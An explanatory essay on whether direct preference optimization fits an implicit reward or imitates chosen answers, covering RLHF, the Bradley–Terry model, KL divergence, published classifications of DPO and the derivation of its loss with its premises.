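# Does direct preference optimization learn a reward or imitate preferred answers?

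## How language models are trained on examples and on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label that says which answer is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first release of ChatGPT. RLHF first fits a separate model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips the separate model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on the pairs with a loss much like that of an ordinary classifier. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", because they argue that the trained model contains a scoring function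 of its own. Other researchers classify DPO as supervised learning, as imitation, or as inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behavior or judgments.

### Learning from examples

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model's distribution over answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The product of several hundred small numbers is unwieldy, so they work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero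 means the answer is more likely.

Pretraining on web text trains a model to continue documents rather than answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a large pretrained model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

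The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and the average runs over the demonstrations. In robotics and reinforcement learning the same procedure goes by the name of behavior cloning: record what an expert did, and raise the probability of doing it. Nobody disputes that this is imitation. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes supervised fine-tuning in just those terms, as teaching the model to imitate a target response. The loss has no term for quality. A demonstration with a mistake in it counts as much as a flawless one, and a bad answer that nobody demonstrated loses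 probability only because the total must stay at one.

### Learning from comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to train on preferences as well as examples. First, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Second, a model should be able to recognize some of what it learned in training without reproducing it. A coding assistant should recognize common programming errors so that it can fix them, and a model trained on text about a misconception held by half the population should not assert it half the time.

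In the original recipe, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning writes two answers to a prompt, and a human labeler picks one. The labeler's pick is called the chosen answer, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected answer, $y_r$. According to Lambert in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, most of the popular datasets now rely on a strong language model to rate other models' outputs.

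To turn such choices into numbers, researchers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

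The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives an even split, a gap of 1 gives a 73% preference for the better answer, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, adding a final layer that outputs a single number in place of next-token probabilities. They fit it by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing

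$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

A reward model's loss on a pair of answers is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer one point higher.

In the second stage of two-stage RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model has seen only answers of a certain kind and is unreliable on others, and a policy that chases its scores can collapse onto a handful of answers. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

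$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The model learns to maximize the reward on its own answers minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With beta at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier than under the reference policy incurs a penalty of about 0.23 points of reward. A larger beta keeps the model closer to where it started.

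### Two directions of KL divergence

The distance in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is not symmetric. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence weights each answer by its probability under the distribution written first. When $p$ is a target and $q$ is a model that should approximate it, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the forward divergence and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the reverse. The reverse divergence therefore weights each answer by how often the model gives it.

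Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and one nonsensical answer, C. The target assigns a probability of 49% to A, 49% to B and 2% to C. Suppose also that training can produce only the two imperfect models below.

| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The broad model does better on the forward measure because it covers both good answers, while the narrow one is penalized heavily for almost never giving B. The reverse measure reverses this ranking, since it penalizes the broad model for giving nonsense 40% of the time and penalizes the narrow model only slightly for neglecting B.

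Behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL divergence. Its loss averages log-probabilities over demonstrations, which are samples from the target, and differs from the forward KL only by a constant that training cannot affect. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL because, as Lambert's chapter on DPO shows, it averages over answers sampled from the policy being trained. Some of the arguments about whether preference training counts as imitation depend on this difference. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so at the optimum the direction matters only when something prevents an exact match. The most important case is misspecification, in which no setting of the model's weights represents the target.

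### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same pairs and the same reference policy, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with one substitution. Where the explicit reward model had a score from a separate network, DPO has the quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

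which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it likelier than it was under the reference policy, and a negative one if training has made it less likely. The justification for the substitution is a derivation from the RLHF objective, and the case that DPO learns a reward rests on it.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. A predicted preference of 73% for the chosen answer requires its implicit reward to exceed the rejected answer's by 1. With beta at 0.1, this means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000. Because answers are long, the change per token can still be small. If the whole change came from a chosen answer of 200 tokens, each token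 would need to become about 5% likelier on average.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when the chosen answer's log-probability drops, as long as the rejected answer's drops more.

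DPO became popular because it is convenient. Training needs no sampling and no second network beyond the frozen reference policy, whose log-probabilities developers can compute once and store. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. Many variants followed, including identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps the difference of log-ratios but uses a squared loss to train it toward a fixed target value. Lambert calls the whole family direct alignment algorithms; we call them DPO-style methods.

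### Where DPO stands in 2026

DPO now usually appears as one stage among several. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate versions are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mostly uses tasks where a program can check the result, with a language model as judge for open-ended chat. It has no KL penalty, so it no longer optimizes the objective set out above. On a set of benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after fine-tuning alone. Adding only reinforcement learning raised the average to 71.9, adding only DPO raised it to 72.7, and adding both raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, and the gaps are small.

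Other developers differ in whether and how they use DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open project, was released without further training after DPO, and preference training raised its average on the developers' own benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2%. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs at first made the model less accurate, until the developers switched off a mechanism that spreads work evenly across the parts of the network. *Rufus-Air* (2026), also an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model instead of DPO, so that the reward applies to answers the policy has just written. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work on checkable reasoning tasks and on agents often leaves out preference tuning.

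Training compute has meanwhile shifted toward reinforcement learning. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, a full sweep of DPO settings took about 18 hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture by Lambert (2026), compares the processor hours used for reinforcement learning and for pretraining in several models. Reinforcement learning used about 5% as many hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and more than 170% as many for Beam, released in October 2026. Processor hours somewhat overstate the shift, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which uses the chips less fully.

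An experiment from the Olmo 3 project compared DPO with imitation of the preferred answers, starting both from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen answer from a strong model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from a weak one with 0.6 billion, so no one had to judge individual pairs. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, with a drop on every benchmark. DPO on the pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9, although the score for following precise instructions fell. The team conjectures that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already trained on, so imitating them was no longer useful.

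So DPO taught the model something from the pairs that imitating the better answer in each pair did not. The model may have learned a reward function that separates good reasoning from bad, or something simpler, such as a tendency to avoid whatever the small model does.

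## What imitation and reward learning mean, and how published classifications place DPO

Most of the terms researchers apply to DPO come from robotics and control, where engineers needed machines to learn tasks that nobody could program by hand. The terms have fairly settled meanings in those fields, but the categories overlap because a method can imitate an expert and learn a reward at the same time.

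### Four terms from robotics

Imitation learning means reproducing an expert's behavior from demonstrations. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give a common form of the problem as

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} D(q, p_\pi),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the expert's behavior, $p_\pi$ is the distribution of the learner's, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The KL divergence is one possible choice of $D$. What makes this imitation is the target, namely whatever the expert does. The definition leaves open how the learner gets there.

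Behavior cloning, the most direct form of imitation, is supervised learning on the expert's choices. An early success was ALVINN, a vehicle from 1988 whose small neural network learned from human driving to turn camera images into driving actions. The weakness of behavior cloning is that small errors take the learner into situations the expert never faced, where it makes more errors. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite a theorem that bounds these errors. If a cloned policy errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert met, and a task takes $T$ steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes is $T^2\epsilon$, up to a constant. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, a mistake at every step. It falls to $T\epsilon$, or one mistake in this example, if an expert also labels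 the situations the learner gets into, a procedure known as DAgger.

Reward learning means using evidence about what people want to infer a function that scores behavior. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, and the learner searches for a reward function that the expert's behavior would maximize. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose builders recovered a reward for footsteps from demonstrations. The reward depended on features of the terrain, so the robot could also plan its steps on different terrain. The usual reason for wanting a reward as well as a policy is that the reward can be used to score behavior that nobody demonstrated. However, the evidence rarely determines a single reward function, and Sun and van der Schaar stress that different assumptions lead to different reward models.

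Osa and colleagues define reinforcement learning as learning a policy through repeated trials and evaluations to maximize an expected reward. The reward usually comes with the task, like the score in an Atari game. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with imitation, which needs no predefined reward because the expert directly provides behavior that is at least good.

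Supervised learning means fitting a mapping from inputs to labels on a dataset of examples, whatever the labels represent. Training on an expert's actions is behavior cloning, while training on judgments of which of two answers is better can produce a reward model.

### Methods that imitate by way of a reward

Textbooks count inverse reinforcement learning as a kind of imitation. Gammelli and colleagues name it and behavior cloning as the two primary approaches to imitation learning, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of control engineering, makes the same division. The reason is that a learner that infers the reward the expert was pursuing, then finds a policy that maximizes it, ends up behaving like the expert. Showing that DPO learns a reward would therefore not rule out that it imitates.

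Imitation and reinforcement learning can be combined. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) notes that robots commonly learn a skill by imitation first and then improve it by reinforcement learning. The Go program AlphaGo also began by imitating human games. Two-stage RLHF follows this pattern too, since its reference policy comes from supervised fine-tuning.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is harder to place because it fits something that functions as a reward and uses it to score the learner's own attempts, yet its only aim is to match the expert. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator $D$ takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to raise that estimate for its own actions, with $\log D$ as its reward, as *Reinforcement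 Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains in a survey of methods. The discriminator is trained again on the learner's new behavior, and the cycle repeats. If the learner matches the expert completely, the best discriminator gives every action the same score, so the reward no longer separates good actions from bad ones.

Specialists disagree about how to classify GAIL. Osa and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on inverse reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar list it under imitation, in a table that marks imitation methods as having no learned reward model.

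IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2021, derives both a policy and a reward from one function fitted to demonstrations. This Q-function estimates the total reward to come if the learner takes a given action now. The policy gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values, and the reward for a single step is the difference between the value of the action and the value of the situation it leads to. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) places this work under offline imitation learning and describes it as learning a reward function. DPO similarly derives a policy and an implicit reward from one set of numbers, but it starts from comparisons rather than demonstrations.

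These methods also show that we can't classify a method as imitation or reinforcement learning by whether it minimizes the forward or the reverse KL divergence. Sun and van der Schaar tabulate three adversarial methods for matching an expert, each of which minimizes a different divergence. FAIRL minimizes the forward KL divergence, AIRL the reverse, and GAIL the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the two.

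### How published works classify DPO

Classifications of DPO vary more than those of GAIL. Lambert's textbook chapter presents DPO as a way to solve the RLHF problem. He thinks readers often see that DPO's loss trains a policy but miss that the same loss fits a reward model. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes DPO in nearly the opposite way, as training a policy by supervised learning without having to learn a reward model.

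Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, also call DPO supervised and, unusually, give a criterion. In their view, DPO is neither reinforcement learning nor offline reinforcement learning, the variety that learns from data collected beforehand, because it raises the likelihood of some answers and lowers that of others on a fixed dataset. They nevertheless discuss DPO in the survey's chapter on reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026), a study of research agents, calls DPO offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, a small experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model, call it reinforcement learning on the ground that it optimizes the same objective as RLHF.

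Sun and van der Schaar classify both DPO and two-stage RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning, because both infer people's preferences or objectives from feedback. Their definition is broader than that of Osa and colleagues, for whom inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. The practical reason for the broader definition is that comparisons are often the only evidence developers can collect in bulk.

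Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the most exact description in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a study of why reinforcement learning helps in fine-tuning. They distinguish global reward models, which can assign any score to a complete answer, from local ones, whose score must be the log-probability that some language model gives the answer, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Since probabilities add up to one, a local reward model cannot raise its score for one answer without lowering its score for another. Leaving the reference policy aside, Swamy and colleagues describe DPO as a classifier that chooses among local reward models. Each local reward model corresponds to exactly one language model, so choosing a reward also means choosing a policy. They use this equivalence to prove under what conditions DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same result.

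| Work | Its wording for DPO | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | "learning a reward model at its core" | The function that the loss fits |
| *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* | "without having to learn a reward model" | Whether there is a separate reward network |
| Wang and colleagues | "operates within a supervised learning paradigm" | The loss and the fixed dataset |
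| *OffSeeker* | "a widely used offline RL method" | Learning from preference data without interaction |
| Yu and colleagues | "a reinforcement learning approach" | The objective that DPO shares with RLHF |
| Sun and van der Schaar | "can be viewed as IRL methods" (with RLHF) | The inference of objectives from feedback |
| Swamy and colleagues | "a trajectory-level classification problem over local reward models" | The loss and the set of rewards it can choose from |

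Several of these labels are compatible. DPO can be supervised, as Wang and colleagues say, and also fit a reward, as Lambert says, since developers train explicit reward models with a supervised loss too. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two views, describing DPO as a supervised objective for a reward-maximization problem.

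The disagreement over whether DPO learns a reward model is also partly about wording. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* gives the formula for the implicit reward just after saying that no reward model is needed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) avoids the problem by listing DPO's reward modeling as implicit and RLHF's as explicit. Agreeing on terms would still leave the factual question of whether the formula, which assigns a number to every answer, assigns good numbers.

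Only the label "reinforcement learning" causes real conflict. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, define reinforcement learning as learning by interaction with an environment that returns rewards or penalties, yet they list DPO among the field's advanced techniques. Standard DPO does not fit their definition, because the model produces nothing during training that could be rewarded. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) makes this point in reinforcement learning terms, calling DPO an off-policy algorithm, one that learns from answers other than the model's current ones, and says that this limits its exploration.

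The case for the label rests on the objective that DPO shares with RLHF, but the two can share an optimum and still behave differently during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that PPO optimizes the reward directly, from noisy estimates, whereas there is no theorem for how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) mostly sorts methods along three axes instead of into families: the assumed model of preferences, the way training limits departures from the reference policy, and the source of the data. DPO and PPO-based RLHF both assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, but they differ on the other two axes. RLHF applies an explicit KL penalty throughout training, while DPO's constraint is implicit and holds only at the optimum. RLHF uses newly generated answers,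 while DPO uses a fixed dataset. The scheme is meant to predict how a method will fail, and it does this better than a single label. It has no axis for imitation, because every method in the comparison learns from human judgments of some kind.

### Four tests

The criteria behind the published labels and the definitions from robotics suggest four separate tests, two about what a method learns and two about how it learns. It is useful to apply them to online DPO as well as to behavior cloning, two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO. In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training, a person or another model judges them, and the DPO loss is applied to the resulting pairs.

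**Which distribution does the method aim at?** Behavior cloning aims at the distribution of the demonstrator's answers. Two-stage RLHF aims at the reference policy reweighted so that answers with a high reward become more likely, a distribution that nobody has to have produced. The derivation of DPO gives it the same target, but this classification is provisional. The derivation describes the optimum, and a model trained on a finite set of pairs may learn a different distribution. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* also disputes the usual account of the target, claiming that RLHF itself implicitly imitates the distribution of chosen answers.

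The target can also depend on where the pairs come from. *IR³* (2026), a study of how to recover the reward behind a trained model, includes an attempt to recreate an "expert" language model from its outputs. One baseline was supervised fine-tuning on those outputs. Another was DPO, with the expert's outputs as chosen answers and the starting model's outputs as rejected ones. DPO did better than fine-tuning on all three measures. Although both baselines were meant to copy the expert, *IR³* lists only the fine-tuning one under "imitation learning", so it applies that label based on the training procedure rather than the purpose.

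**Does the method fit a reward that ranks unseen answers?** To pass this test, training must fit the score to judgments of quality, and the score must carry over to answers outside the training data. Ranking answers is not enough, because a model trained by behavior cloning also does that. It might give one answer a log-probability of −40 and another −45, which already makes it a local reward model by Swamy and colleagues' definition. But its ranking reflects how likely the demonstrator was to write each answer, and a long answer tends to score below a short one regardless of quality.

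Behavior cloning fails the first requirement. Two-stage RLHF passes, within limits, because its second stage scores answers that the labelers never saw. DPO meets the first requirement, since its loss fits the implicit reward to the labelers' choices. Whether it meets the second is an empirical question. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the implicit reward lost up to 7% in accuracy, compared with explicit reward models, on data unlike the training data. A drop of that size would make the implicit reward a worse reward model, but it would still be a reward model.

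The learner's own samples are judged during training in two-stage RLHF and online DPO, but not in behavior cloning or DPO. DPO can still use samples from the learner that were judged before training. For *OffSeeker*, researchers had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. Once DPO began, the model's new outputs were not judged.

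This test separates methods that can discover and correct their own new mistakes from those that cannot. It does not separate imitation from reinforcement learning, because DAgger and GAIL are imitation methods that involve feedback on what the learner does.

Behavior cloning and DPO both use a supervised loss, because each compares the model's output with a label already in the data. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model is trained with a supervised loss but the policy is not, because the policy learns from scores on its own answers, with no label for what it should have written. Online DPO uses a supervised loss similar to a classifier's, but its data changes with the model, so its data collection resembles reinforcement learning.

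| Test | Behavior cloning | Two-stage RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | The demonstrator's answers | The reference policy, reweighted by the learned reward | As for RLHF (provisional) | As for RLHF (provisional) |
| Fits a reward that ranks unseen answers | No | Yes, in a separate network | Fits one; ranking of unseen answers provisional | Fits one; ranking of unseen answers provisional |
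| Learner's samples judged during training | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervised loss | Yes | For the reward model only | Yes | Yes, on changing data |

DPO matches behavior cloning on the two tests of procedure and, if its derivation holds in practice, matches RLHF on the two tests of what a method learns. This explains how careful authors can classify the same short formula in opposite ways. Anyone can settle the lower two rows by reading the algorithm. The provisional entries could be resolved by evidence from trained models, because they depend on which answers the models assign probability to and how well their implicit rewards score answers that no labeler compared.

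## The argument that DPO learns a reward

The claim that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF and fits a reward in the process rests on a derivation of about half a page. Rafailov and colleagues solve the RLHF objective exactly, then use the solution to rewrite the reward-model loss in terms of the policy.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. Both parts of the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit under one average:

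$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by beta and flipping the sign turns this into a minimization. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then gives

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator does not add up to one over all answers, so we divide it by its own total, $Z(x)$:

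$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work.

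The table below applies the formula to a prompt with three possible answers, with beta at 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 17.9% | −1.03 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 29.2% | −0.03 |
| C | 20% | 2 | 52.9% | 0.97 |

For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to solve the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

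$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last column of the table shows the first of these two terms. Each entry equals the answer's reward minus $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.03 for all three answers, so the log-ratios recover the rewards except for that constant.

The constant is still unknown, but it drops out. Under the Bradley–Terry model a choice depends only on the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. If $u(y)$ stands for the term that remains, the value of $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for answer $y$, the predicted preference is

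$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(u(y_1) - u(y_2)\big).$$

In the example, the gap between C and A is 2 by either measure, which predicts that 88% of labelers prefer C.

The optimal policy is unknown too, because it depends on the unknown reward. DPO replaces it with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts the weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss expresses this objective as a quantity to minimize. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that two-stage RLHF uses a network to approximate the true reward, while DPO uses one to approximate the true reward's optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same steps work for rankings of several answers, since the constant cancels there as well.

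### Four premises

The algebra is exact but describes an ideal case. We need four premises to conclude that a trained model's implicit reward matches the labelers' reward.

1. Labelers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, for some reward $r^*$. This makes choices depend on reward gaps alone, which is why the unknown constant cancels. It also gives the fitted numbers their meaning. If people choose in some other way, the loss still has a solution, but the solution need not be anyone's reward.
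2. The reference policy gives every answer some probability, and beta is positive. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, and its log-ratio would be undefined. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the premise holds formally. In practice, sampling almost never turns up the least likely answers, and labelers then have no chance to judge them.
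3. Some setting of the model's weights represents the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for a policy that can take any probabilities at all, which no finite network can do. Under misspecification, DPO and two-stage RLHF can give different models.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss, on enough comparisons to tie all the answers together. The loss constrains only answers that appear in some pair. If each pair has just one label, a sufficiently flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps, so there may be no minimum to reach.

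If all four premises hold, then $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$, and the trained model is also the optimal RLHF policy for $r^*$. An explicit reward model also needs the Bradley–Terry premise, along with its own versions of the premises about representation and training. Evidence that people do not choose according to the Bradley–Terry model therefore weakens the case that either method learns what people want.

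Rafailov and colleagues tested the conclusion about the policy on a task with a known reward. The model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. For each of 25,000 review openings, the classifier ranked four continuations, which yielded six preference pairs. Across 22 training runs of DPO, PPO and other methods, the researchers measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

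Since the two methods pursue the same objective, DPO came closer to the optimum here. The result is also encouraging because the labels violated the Bradley–Terry assumption. The continuation with the higher score always won, whereas under Bradley–Terry the worse one would win some of the time. Still, the language model was small (GPT-2 Large), and the task involved a single quality that is easy to detect in text.

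### What comparisons can determine

DPO does not need to recover the constant that the log-ratios leave out. Two rewards are called equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that such rewards also have the same optimal policy. Adding 5 points to every reward in the table would multiply all three unscaled weights and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the optimal probabilities would not change.

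Rafailov and colleagues then prove that each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. In the example, subtracting 1.03 from each reward gives this member. There cannot be a second, because if two such members differed by some amount $f(x)$, the probabilities in one policy would be those in the other times $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both sets of probabilities must add up to one, so $f(x)$ must be zero.

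DPO ties the reward to a language model's probabilities, so the scores of all answers to a prompt cannot rise together, a restriction that Swamy and colleagues' notion of a local reward model highlights. If the policy can take any form, this restriction removes only the freedom to add the same constant to every answer's score, which doesn't affect which answers are preferred.

Anyone who uses the implicit reward as a score can compare only answers to the same prompt. An answer to a medical question with an implicit reward of 2 is not necessarily better than an answer to a coding question with an implicit reward of 1. Explicit reward models have the same limitation, since they too learn from differences between answers to the same prompt.

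The optimal policy depends on the scale of the reward as well as the ranking. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a study of the effects of removing a single bias from a reward, that multiplying the reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing beta by it. Doubling every reward in the table would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the optimal probability of C from 53% to 80%. The Bradley–Terry model does determine the scale, because it predicts 88% agreement among labelers for a reward gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4. But estimating the scale requires data on how often labelers disagree, and a dataset that records only one winner per pair has little of that.

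Comparisons also don't show why labelers prefer an answer. Lamparth and colleagues note that if better answers also tend to be longer, a reward for length can be indistinguishable from a reward for quality.

### The triviality objection

The formula for the implicit reward works for any two language models, however they came about. Choose any model $\pi$ and define $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

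$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \pi(y\mid x),$$

which already adds up to one. So every model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. The proof needs no labelers, no comparisons and no training. Its only condition is that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer that the model can give.

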